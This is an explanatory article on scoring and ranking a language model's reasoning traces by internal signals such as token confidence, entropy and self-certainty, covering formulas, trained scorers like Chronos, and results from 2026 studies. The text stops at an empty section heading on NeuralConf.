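# Ranking a language model's reasoning traces by its internal signals, without checking the facts

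## Scoring a reasoning trace versus checking its answer

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a mathematics or science question, and another attempt at the same question may reason differently and reach a different answer. Someone who collects several attempts has to pick one answer, often without knowing the correct one. One way to pick is to rank the attempts by internal signals, without checking the facts. These signals are quantities the model computed while writing each attempt, such as how confidently it predicted each word.

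### Basic terms

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word or part of a rare one. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next, given the question and everything written so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats, so one question can lead to many different texts. A reasoning trace is one such text, from the first line of working to the final answer, and several traces for the same question are called candidates.

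An internal signal is any quantity other than the text that someone can read from the model during generation. Examples include next-token probabilities and hidden states (the vectors that the model's layers compute for each token). A scorer is a formula or a small trained model that turns a trace's internal signals into one number.

Suppose a model writes ten reasoning traces for a question. Four reach the right answer and six share the same wrong one. Single-sample accuracy, which papers often report as Pass@1, is the share of traces that reach the right answer, here 40%. A majority vote returns the most common answer, which here is wrong. Best-of-N selection returns the answer of the highest-scoring of N traces, so it succeeds here if one of the four correct traces scores highest.

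AUROC measures the scorer itself. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The ten candidates form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong trace. If the correct trace scores higher in 18 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC does not guarantee that the top-scoring trace is correct. If one wrong trace scores highest and the four correct traces come next, the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83, but best-of-N still returns the wrong answer.

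### Two traces for one journey

A car drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns over the same road at 40 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip?

In one trace, the model calculates that the car takes 2 hours on the way out and 3 on the way back, then divides 240 km by 5 hours to get 48 km/h. In another, it averages 60 and 40 km/h to get 50 km/h. Both traces are fluent and their arithmetic is correct, but the second relies on the false premise that the car's average speed is the average of its two speeds. That would be true only if the car spent equal time at each speed, and it spends longer on the slow leg.

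*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, describes the typical incorrect answer among the models it tested as a wrong premise carried confidently to a conclusion. It compares two explanations of the same exam question, one from a smaller model and one from a larger model of the same family. The explanations have the same length, form and confident wording, but they differ on one anatomical fact, which decides the answer.

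Finding the fault in the 50 km/h trace requires a factual check, which tests the trace against something other than the model's own signals, for example by working out the hours or running a line of code. A later section describes the kinds of check available. A scorer instead measures how sharply the model predicted the tokens of "60 plus 40, divided by 2", and a model may predict a familiar shortcut very sharply.

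### What a score depends on

Write θ for the model's weights, x for the prompt and y for the trace. A score is a function of these three alone:

score = f(θ, x, y)

Whether the answer is true depends on the question, the answer and the state of the world, w:

truth = g(x, y, w)

Since w appears only in the second line, the world can change while the score stays where it was.

For example, António Guterres's term as UN secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, and on 4 December the Security Council had yet to agree on a successor, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The next secretary-general is due to start on 1 January 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. If we score a December trace that answers "Who is the UN secretary-general?" with Guterres, then score it again in January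 with the same weights and prompt, every probability is the same, and so is the score. But if the handover went to schedule, the answer is now false. No choice of f can detect the change, because f has the same inputs on both dates.

A trace's score carries some information about the facts, because the model's weights were trained on data that described, for example, who held which office. Ranking would be useless otherwise. But the information stops where the training data stop. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens beyond that point, using 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The questions were written from dated records of who held each position. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022, names Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania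 in 2024, when Shapiro was governor, because Wolf held the office at the cutoff.

Elbadry and colleagues then tested whether common signals could separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not. Across six models, token probability and entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token distribution is, were both close to guessing, with mean AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53.

Elbadry and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on hidden states for this purpose, and it did much better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93. This result is consistent with the argument, because the classifier predicts only that a fact is likely to have changed, which a model can partly infer from its training data. It does not supply the new answer. Its output also depends only on θ, x and y, so it would be the same whoever succeeded Wolf. They therefore use the classifier to decide which answers to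 look up.

The question alone determines the car's average speed, so the answer will never change, unlike the holder of an office. A score could therefore track the truth perfectly in principle. Whether it does in practice depends on what the model has learned. A model that has learned the shortcut can give the wrong answer, 50, with high confidence for as long as its weights stay the same.

### Correct, valid, confident

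Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse. Its answer is correct if it matches the truth. Its steps are valid if each follows from the question and earlier steps and none relies on a false claim. The model was confident if its next-token distributions were sharply peaked as it wrote.

If valid steps lead to an answer, the answer is correct, but invalid steps can also lead to a correct answer. A third trace for the car could claim 3 hours for the way out and 2 hours for the way back. Both claims are false, but the total is still 5 hours, so the answer is 48 km/h.

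It is hard to measure how often this happens, because few traces can be checked by a program. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a collection of synthetic grade-school word problems. The software that generates each problem also records which quantities a solution needs and how they depend on one another. A checker can therefore test whether a trace defines every name before using it, uses the right quantities in each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity the question asks for. They trained a small model of 124 million parameters only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several levels of difficulty, some harder than any in its training.

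| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

On problems within the range of the training data, a correct answer almost always meant a valid trace. On the hardest problems, it was much weaker evidence. Of the 750 invalid traces on those problems, 384 parsed and had correct arithmetic, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. One trace from the study adds 7 to an owl's number of cells, when the problem calls for adding it to the number of organs. Both numbers are 0, so the final answer is still correct.

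Luck of this kind is unusually common in iGSM. All its arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so there are only 23 possible values, and multiplying by zero removes the effect of earlier mistakes in the chain. The 31.6% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for other tasks or larger models. It does show that a trace's validity and its answer's correctness can often differ, even when a model is trained only on valid reasoning. The study also reports some valid traces with wrong answers, which should be impossible. These occur because the checker examines which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them.

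In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces from different problems. It never wrote a valid trace, but it still solved 82% of the problems within its training range. A model trained to answer without a trace solved 88%. On easy problems, then, the trace may have had little to do with the answer.

Estimates of how often ordinary language models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of their correct answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied three frontier models on very hard physics questions. Of 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. The two studies define a flaw differently. The first used a cut-off on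 a quality score, while Yeadon and colleagues looked for any false claim, including one made while exploring an approach that the model later dropped. Even so, flawed reasoning seems much less common behind the frontier models' correct answers.

On average, the validity of a trace's steps correlates with the correctness of its answer. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models look for defects in solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The panel flagged an average of 4.86 defects per trace when the answer was wrong and 0.99 when it was right. For defects it rated fatal, the averages were 2.31 and 0.17. But a long trace can contain mistakes that don't affect its answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps of a trace feed into its final answer and found that most erroneous steps do not. It concludes that ranking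 traces only by the validity of their steps would probably do poorly in best-of-N selection.

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer. Elbadry and colleagues collected outdated answers, including names of people who had left office before the model's cutoff. Of these names, 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer, so the model was more confident in them than in half of its correct answers. A ranking by internal signals uses measurements like entropy as a stand-in for correctness, without examining the steps.

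### Why ranking can still help

A proxy for correctness may be good enough, because ranking only needs a correct candidate among the samples and a score that tends to place it above the wrong ones.

Sampling several traces often produces at least one correct one. If each trace independently has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of N is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 89% when p is 0.2 and N is 10. A majority vote could easily fail in that case, since on average eight of the ten traces are wrong and many of them may share the same wrong answer. If p is zero because the model makes the same false assumption every time, no ranking can help.

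The score only has to be right more often than wrong when comparing traces. In *Chronos*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on how the model's confidence changes along a trace. Without checking any answers, they used it to select the top-scoring tenth of 128 candidates and took a score-weighted vote among them. On 30 problems from a 2025 Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 55.4% with a single sample, 60.6% with a majority vote over all 128 candidates, and 74.4% with the score-weighted vote.

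Scoring the traces does not always improve on a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME problems, the same model scored 86.7% with either method. On a set of graduate-level science questions, an older method that averages confidence over tokens scored 69.0%, slightly below the 70.8% from a plain majority vote.

A score can also follow accuracy closely on average and still be misleading for a particular trace. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores a trace from its text, without internal signals, and rewards sentences that form a well-built argument. Across 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. Yet one trace about the chemistry of oxygen scored 0.86 with a wrong answer. Its reasoning was orderly and included a double-check, but it rested on the assumption that acid speeds up oxygen's reactions. A hesitant trace that reached the right psychiatric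 diagnosis scored 0.42. Predicting which benchmarks a model does well on is also different from comparing two candidates for one question, so the correlation of 0.74 is limited evidence that the score would help someone choose between 48 and 50.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. They write that their scorer "may still validate hallucinations if they exhibit consistent internal signal patterns", where hallucinations are fluent but false statements. The 50 km/h trace could be an example. If the model averages 60 and 40 as steadily as it divides 240 by 5, its signals give no reason to prefer 48.

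## Computing a score from token probabilities

The simplest scorers need no training. They apply a formula to the next-token distribution at every step of a trace, then reduce the resulting numbers to a single score. The formula and the reduction method both affect the ranking, and changing the reduction method can reverse it.

### Signals at a single step

A model has a vocabulary of V tokens, and pⱼ is the probability of the j-th most likely token at one step. All logarithms are natural. Most scores start from one of four signals.

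| Signal | Formula | Probabilities needed | When the model is more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sampled token | log p(sampled token) | The sampled token only | Usually higher |
| Token confidence | −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ, over the top k tokens | The top k tokens | Higher |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, over all V tokens | The whole vocabulary | Lower |
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ log(V·pⱼ), over all V tokens | The whole vocabulary | Higher |

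The log-probability of the sampled token takes the least computation of these signals, but it depends on which token is drawn. If a token has a probability of 0.98 and the program draws it, the log-probability is −0.02. If the program draws an alternative with a probability of 0.01 from the same distribution, the log-probability is −4.61. The other signals depend only on the distribution, so they are the same in both cases. Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-probability over a trace. Ranking traces by low perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by high average log-probability.

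*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) defines self-certainty as KL(U‖p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution U over all tokens and the model's distribution p. It is zero when p is uniform and grows as p becomes more peaked. The reverse, KL(p‖U), equals log V minus the entropy of p, where V is the vocabulary size, so it would rank traces exactly as average entropy does. Entropy gives very unlikely tokens almost no weight, but KL(U‖p) weights every token equally, so self-certainty mostly measures how improbable the many thousands of unsuitable tokens are.

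Taking log V out of the sum shows how self-certainty relates to token confidence:

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ log pⱼ − log V

The first term is token confidence with k equal to V, and the second is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept only the top k tokens. Papers sometimes use the same name for different scores. For example, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) calls the top-k version "self-certainty", so anyone comparing results needs to check k. That paper also uses the log-probability of the most likely token and a version of entropy that covers only the top tokens.

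Kang and colleagues compared these signals by sampling up to 64 solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and returning the one with the best score. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 52.0% when ranking by perplexity, but raised it from 54.6% to 56.7% when ranking by self-certainty. A majority vote over 64 candidates did much better than either, at 63.4%.

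Perplexity also gave better scores to longer responses and to responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens have high probabilities. Self-certainty hardly varied with length and was lower for responses without an answer.

### Why token confidence rises with certainty

Token confidence is a negative mean log-probability that rises as the model becomes more certain. It averages over the alternatives as well as the most likely token, and the alternatives' log-probabilities move further from zero as they become less likely. The negative log-probability of the most likely token alone would fall, because a likelier token has a log-probability closer to zero.

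With k = 3, if the top three probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their negative logarithms are 0.02, 4.61 and 4.61, and the token confidence is about 3.08. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the negative logarithms are 0.92, 1.20 and 1.20, and the token confidence is about 1.11. The top token's term is 0.90 lower in the peaked distribution than in the flatter one, but each of the other two terms is 3.40 higher. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains the higher confidence the same way: as the distribution concentrates, the lower-ranked probabilities shrink and their negative logarithms grow.

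This reasoning assumes that the top k tokens hold most of the probability. Suppose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1. With k = 3, the token confidence is 2.30, higher than the 1.11 above, even though the probability is now split among ten tokens rather than three. Such steps seem uncommon. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* that the top five tokens held 93.9% of the probability per step when GPT-OSS-20B solved coding problems. They use k = 5, while the code from Fu and colleagues requests the top 20 log-probabilities. A larger k gives more weight to very unlikely tokens, so scores computed with different values of k are not comparable.

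Kang and colleagues prove that a small training step towards a token raises self-certainty at that position exactly when the token's probability exceeds Σ pⱼ², the sum of the squared probabilities. For the flat distribution of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, this sum is 0.34, so training towards the 0.4 token raises self-certainty, while training towards either of the others lowers it at first. Since training mostly reinforces tokens that the model already favours, it tends to make the model more certain of the tokens it was taught to write. This is a reason to expect a link between certainty and good answers, but only to the extent that the training rewarded good answers.

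### From a trajectory to one number

A trace's confidence trajectory is the list of its token confidences in order, so a trace of 20,000 tokens has 20,000 values. The obvious summary is the mean over the whole trace. Fu and colleagues confirmed that this mean tends to be higher for correct traces, using 4,096 traces for each of the 30 Harvard-MIT tournament problems (HMMT). But they note that it can hide a short breakdown in the reasoning among many confident tokens, and that it is available only once the trace is finished.

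Their alternatives start from a sliding window. For each token, they average the confidence of the preceding 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, which smooths out single-token noise while still showing where in the trace confidence was low. This gives a list of window means, which again needs a summary:

- The lowest window is the minimum of the list. Fu and colleagues chose it partly because a program can track it during generation and stop a trace that falls too low.
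- The mean of the lowest 10% of windows is less dependent on one extreme. They observed that confidence drops sharply where a trace repeats tokens such as "wait", "however" and "think again", and that errors often follow. They settled on 10% because it worked well across their models and datasets.
- The tail mean skips the windows and averages the last 2,048 tokens. Their reasons are that long reasoning often gets worse towards the end, and that the last steps decide the answer.

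How we summarize confidence can change which trace ranks first. Suppose two traces each consist of six non-overlapping windows of equal length. A steady trace has a confidence of 5 in every window, so its mean and minimum are both 5. An uneven trace has five windows of 6 and one of 1.8, so its mean is 5.3 and its minimum is 1.8. The uneven trace ranks first by mean but second by minimum. If we score only the tail, taken here as the last window, the uneven trace gets 1.8 if the dip comes last and 6 otherwise.

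Which summary is better depends on how long a mistake lowers confidence. If the drop is brief, a minimum will detect it but a mean may not. Kang and colleagues argue that the effect lasts longer. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation goes wrong at the start, and self-certainty is then lower in all the later steps, even though those steps are correct in themselves. A mean works well in that case.

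The evidence does not clearly favour either the whole-trace mean or the summaries that use only part of the trace. Fu and colleagues compared them on 23 combinations of model and dataset, each time using the score to discard 90% of 512 candidates before a weighted vote. Average accuracy was 83.9% with the whole-trace mean, 84.0% with the lowest 10% of windows, 84.4% with the lowest window and 84.5% with the tail mean. A plain majority vote reached 83.0%. These differences are small compared with the variation between models. On the HMMT problems, for example, the whole-trace mean was more accurate than the lowest window with DeepSeek-8B (84.3% against 79.0%) but less accurate with GPT-OSS-120B (80.3% against 92.0%).

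Scoring traces by only their first 10% of tokens gave 81.9%, worse than not scoring them at all. Fu and colleagues say this is because early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore possible plans.

A score can focus on the weak parts of a trace even when only the sampled tokens' probabilities are available. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores a trace by the least likely 10% of its sampled tokens, on the grounds that most other tokens are generic and do little to separate good traces from bad. This may add little in practice, since the paper's rankings barely changed when it used the mean log-probability of the whole trace instead. The correlation between the two was 0.983.

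### Falling uncertainty

If a score uses only a trace's mean confidence or its lowest-confidence window, a trace whose confidence rises gets the same score as one with the same values in reverse order. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) accounts for order by adding a multiple of the gain in confidence along the trace to its mean confidence, which lowers the score if confidence falls.

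The net change may be a poor choice, however. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracked the entropy of the model's distribution over possible answers, rather than next tokens, after each reasoning step. The total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high when entropy fell at every step, but 69 of the 221 traces that met this condition (31%) were still wrong.

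Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, looked at next-token entropy instead, and at individual falls. They found that correct traces have more falls in entropy than incorrect ones, and larger ones, up to the point where the model stops reasoning and writes its answer. On problems from AIME 2024, the average entropy of correct traces declined more sharply than that of incorrect ones. To turn this into a score, they add up the falls and divide by the logarithm of the length:

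rₜ = max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − ε, 0)

score = Σ rₜ / log(T + 1)

Here Hₜ is the entropy at token t, T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and ε, set to 0.01, removes tiny fluctuations.

The formula counts falls in entropy and ignores rises, so a trace that fluctuates can outscore one that declines steadily. Entropies of 2, 1 and 0 contain falls totalling 2 and score about 1.44, if we ignore ε. Entropies of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 contain falls totalling 3 and score about 1.54, although the net decline is smaller. Real traces look more like the second case. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Jiang and colleagues report that the rises in a trace add up to about as much as the falls. Dividing by a logarithm also corrects only weakly for length, so a long trace can get a high score from ordinary fluctuations.

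These problems matter less in training, which is what Jiang and colleagues intended the score for. They add the score to a model's reward only when its final answer is correct, so a wrong answer is never rewarded for falls in entropy. A second phase of training then rewards shorter responses. With both phases, the best of four runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 68.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for standard reinforcement learning. The mean of the four runs was 66.1%.

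Because the method requires checking that the answer is correct, it suits tasks with known answers, such as the mathematics problems used in training, but cannot be used directly to rank unchecked candidates. Jiang and colleagues caution that a fall in entropy does not show that a step is valid.

### The probability of each answer after each step

Next-token entropy mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about wording. In multiple-choice questions, we can measure uncertainty about the answer alone. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cut a finished trace after each reasoning step, append the words "Final Answer:" and run the model once on the result. They convert the scores for the option letters into probabilities that sum to one, and record the probability of the option that the trace eventually chose. The T steps give a sequence q₁, ..., q_T, which they average in three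 ways.

The simplest score is the plain mean of qᵢ, the probability of the chosen option at step i. Another score replaces each qᵢ with a measure of the gap between the two most likely options at that step. The paper recommends a weighted mean that gives step i a weight of exp(β·i/T), where T is the number of steps, so that later steps count for more. Suppose the chosen options at three successive steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The plain mean is 0.6 and, with β = 3, the weighted mean is 0.77. If the order is reversed, the plain mean is still 0.6 but the weighted mean is 0.43.

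Yu and colleagues tested the method on four multiple-choice benchmarks with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Model and benchmark | Entropy | Perplexity | STEP, plain mean | STEP, later steps weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
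| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from asking about the answer at each step. Weighting the later steps adds less than 0.01 in every case. But Yu and colleagues generated only one trace per question, so each AUROC compares traces for different questions. A score could do well on this test by separating questions that are easy for the model from hard ones, which would not help anyone choose between traces for the same question.

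STEP only works when there is a fixed list of possible answers and each begins with a different token. The car question would qualify only if it came with options, such as A (48 km/h) and B (50 km/h). The reasoning must also divide into clear steps. Yu and colleagues expect less benefit on formal symbolic tasks, where the answer depends on exact computation and the model does not gradually narrow down the options. STEP also needs an extra run of the model for every step, although these runs generate no new text.

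### Unsure at first, confident at the end

Free-form output such as a computer program has no list of options, and two correct programs may have little text in common, so a majority vote over matching answers doesn't work either. Choosing the most confident candidate instead can favor incorrect programs. Kong and colleagues examined the LiveCodeBench coding problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time. On these problems, incorrect programs had a higher mean confidence than correct ones (9.03 against 8.79). The incorrect programs also included more cases of extremely high confidence, which are the ones chosen when selecting the highest score.

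Their explanation is that a model that is confident from the start of a hard problem has often settled on an approach too early. They call their alternative rule Consilience, and it rewards confidence at the end while penalising confidence at the beginning:

score = (final confidence) − α × (initial confidence)

Each term is a mean of token confidences, and α = 3. The final term covers the last 20% of the reasoning. The initial term covers a stretch of the same length, starting after the first 5% of tokens, which are similar in every candidate. Scoring only the reasoning, without the final answer, usually gave the best results, because a model tends to state its conclusion confidently whether or not it is right.

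The rule changes the ranking of the steady and uneven traces from earlier. In this table, the first and last of the six windows represent the initial and final stretches.

| Summary | Steady trace (all windows 5) | Uneven trace, dip in first window | Uneven trace, dip in last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace mean | 5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Lowest window | 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Last window | 5 | 6 | 1.8 |
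| Consilience, α = 3 | −10 | 0.6 | −16.2 |

With 64 candidates per problem, Consilience raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 65.7% for a single sample to 69.7%. Picking the candidate with the highest mean confidence gave 64.5%, and using the tail mean gave 62.5%, both worse than choosing at random. The gain came from the harder problems. When Kong and colleagues split the problems into three equal groups by difficulty, Consilience beat mean confidence by 88.6% to 74.9% in the middle group and by 17.2% to 13.4% in the hardest, but was slightly behind in the easiest, at 99.1% to 100%.

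One problem that shows this pattern asks for the longest downward path in a tree on which no value appears twice. Only 4 of 128 candidates from Qwen3-80B solved it. The candidate with the highest mean confidence immediately adopted a rule to stop searching a branch at any repeated value, and never revisited it. That rule misses every valid path that starts lower down. The candidate that Consilience selected used its first 2,048 tokens to consider where a path could start. It concluded that a path may begin below the earlier occurrence of the repeated value, and its program was correct.

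When α is above 1, a trace with constant confidence scores higher the less confident it is. With α = 3, a trace whose confidence is c throughout scores c − 3c, or −2c. A trace with a confidence of 3 throughout therefore scores −6 and beats one that rises from 4 to 5, which scores −7. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that too large an α starts to favour traces that are simply confused, and they recommend values between 2 and 5, but the effect is present throughout that range.

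The headline result also does not hold in every test. With the same default settings, Consilience scored 52.0% on HMMT with a Qwen3 model, slightly below the single-sample accuracy of 52.6%. Kong and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which favouring high early confidence improved mathematical reasoning. They attribute the difference from their own findings to problem difficulty, since high early confidence is a good sign on problems that the model usually gets right. The user therefore has to know how hard a problem is for the model before deciding whether to count early confidence for or against a trace.

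Where answers can be compared, voting matters much more than the choice between these scores. On HMMT, the best version of Consilience raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.5% to 80.7% when it picked a single candidate, but a plain majority vote reached 92.7%. Adding Consilience to the vote gave 93.3% at best, the same as adding self-certainty. Kong and colleagues call their rule a fixed heuristic and suggest that a learned selector could improve on it.

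## Training a scorer on how confidence changes over a trace

A fixed formula such as Consilience sets in advance which part of a trace matters and whether confidence there counts for or against the trace. A trained scorer learns both from examples. Its builder collects traces for past questions with known answers, labels each trace right or wrong, and fits a small neural network to predict the label from how confidence changes over the trace.

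In 2026, two groups trained similar networks to score traces by how confidence changes over them, but got very different gains. Chronos, which Zhang and colleagues published in February, beat a majority vote by up to 14 percentage points. NeuralConf, which *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* introduced in May, beat it by less than one point.

### How Chronos computes a score

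Chronos receives the token confidences of a trace's last 2,048 tokens, in order, and nothing else. It treats them as a time series, like hourly readings from a thermometer. Zhang and colleagues kept only the tail because the critical steps and the final answer usually come there. They adapted the network from InceptionTime, an earlier classifier for time series, and it works in four steps:

1. It multiplies each confidence by several learned weights, which turns the single series into 8 or 16 parallel ones.
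2. It slides filters of three different lengths along these series. A filter is a list of learned weights. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by its weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.
3. It places the outputs of all the filters side by side and passes them to another block of filters. There are three blocks, joined by residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Each block then only has to learn a correction, which makes a deep network easier to train.
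4. It adds up the outputs of the blocks. A few final layers reduce the sum to one number, and a sigmoid function maps that number to a score between 0 and 1.

In practice, several trained networks score each trace and Chronos averages their scores.

In step 2, a toy filter with weights −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would detect rises in confidence. Its output is 0 for steady confidences of 5, 5, 5 and 5, and 3 for 2, 2, 5 and 5. For 5, 5, 2 and 2, the weighted sum is −3, which the network replaces with 0. Reversing the signs of the weights gives a filter that detects falls.

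The length of a filter determines the kind of change it detects. Zhang and colleagues tried lengths from 10 to 160 tokens. Ten tokens cover a phrase or a short equation, so a short filter can react to a sudden drop at a single symbol. A filter of 160 tokens would dilute that drop, but it can register a slow decline over a paragraph. If confidence falls steadily by 1 over 160 tokens, it falls by only about 0.06 over any ten of them, which is probably too little for a short filter to distinguish from noise. Stacking the blocks lets the scorer cover longer spans. With the longest filters, one position in the last block draws on up to 478 tokens (1 + 3 × 159).

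The best lengths differed between models. The shortest set (10, 20 and 40 tokens) worked best on traces from DeepSeek-1.5B, and the longest (40, 80 and 160) worked best on traces from Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the longer reasoning chains of Qwen3-4B, the more capable model.

The paper also shows two of Qwen3-4B's attempts at a tournament problem that asks for the sum of three unknowns. In the first, the model derives each unknown exactly and gets the correct answer, 9/√23, or about 1.877. In the second, it works numerically, attributes a mismatch to rounding errors and gives √(7/2), or about 1.871, as the "simplest exact expression". The first trace scores 0.897 and the second 0.012.

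Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wrong trace's wordy ending left a different pattern in the probabilities than the other trace's algebra did. This is plausible, because *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports that tokens made of digits, mathematical symbols or formatting had higher average certainty than tokens made of words in all five models it covers. Chronos's scores may therefore depend partly on how much of the ending consists of formulas. That would help when weak attempts end in prose, but not when a trace contains tidy algebra based on a false premise.

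### What the answer key contributes

Chronos learns from labels. Each training trace gets y = 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and y = 0 if it does not. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy between the labels and the scores ŷ:

loss = −Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

A correct trace with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, while a wrong trace with the same score adds 2.30. The easiest way to reduce the total is to find patterns that occur in the tails of correct traces but not wrong ones.

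After training, the scorer runs on new questions without the answer, a source or a calculator. It still depends on earlier fact-checking, because it learned which patterns went with correct answers from past questions whose answers had been checked. Building such a scorer therefore takes a supply of questions with verifiable answers, which competition mathematics has in plenty. Zhang and colleagues trained only on mathematics and say it is uncertain whether the patterns carry over to creative writing, the humanities or open-ended conversation.

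The labels also depend only on the final answer. The trace that swaps the car's two travel times and still gets 48 km/h would be labeled positive, like the valid one.

Some formulas that need no training also depend on questions with known answers. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* uses a few of these to set how heavily its rule weights a gain in confidence, choosing 10 for two of its models and 3 for the other two. This requires far fewer labels than fitting a network.

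### Chronos's results

Zhang and colleagues trained Chronos on AIME problems from 2000 to 2023, with 32 traces per problem. They tested it on 30 problems from AIME 2025, 30 from HMMT 2025 and 30 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each answer came from a weighted vote among the top tenth of 128 candidates. The table below also includes DeepConf, Fu and colleagues' method. Its column gives the best result among several scores and filter settings, which makes it a demanding baseline.

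| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | DeepConf | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | AIME25 | 24.58% | 37.50% | 40.21% | 44.17% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | HMMT25 | 12.08% | 16.67% | 25.21% | 27.92% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | GPQA | 21.67% | 33.96% | 36.88% | 39.17% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME25 | 78.67% | 86.67% | 85.83% | 86.67% |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT25 | 55.42% | 60.62% | 67.08% | 74.38% |
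| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 59.79% | 70.83% | 68.96% | 71.25% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME25 | 75.21% | 83.96% | 86.46% | 88.75% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT25 | 60.42% | 68.75% | 73.13% | 76.04% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 59.17% | 67.92% | 70.21% | 71.25% |

Chronos beat DeepConf in all nine rows and the majority vote in eight. On the science questions, it beat the majority vote by 0.4 to 5.2 points, although its scorer was trained only on mathematics.

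The scorer adds almost no computation. For a batch of 30 questions, it needs 3.9 billion arithmetic operations, while DeepSeek-1.5B needs about 2,000 trillion to write its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that the scorer adds 0.0005%, though these two figures imply about 0.0002%. Most of the computation goes into generating 128 traces per question.

Because Chronos reads only the tail of a long trace, it also cannot learn to penalise confidence at the beginning, as Kong and colleagues do. An experiment in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* suggests that the beginning matters. When the paper's formula rewarded confidence at the end without subtracting confidence at the start, average accuracy over four models and four mathematics contests fell from 74.6% to 70.2%.

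The same paper shows that a fixed formula can produce gains as large as a trained network's, which is a reason to doubt that training is necessary. On the HMMT problems, its formula raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 70.0% with a majority vote to 83.3%. DeepConf's tail mean, with 90% of the traces filtered out, reached the same accuracy. Both methods used 512 candidates per question, four times as many as Chronos, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Chronos.

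### NeuralConf and the end of the trace

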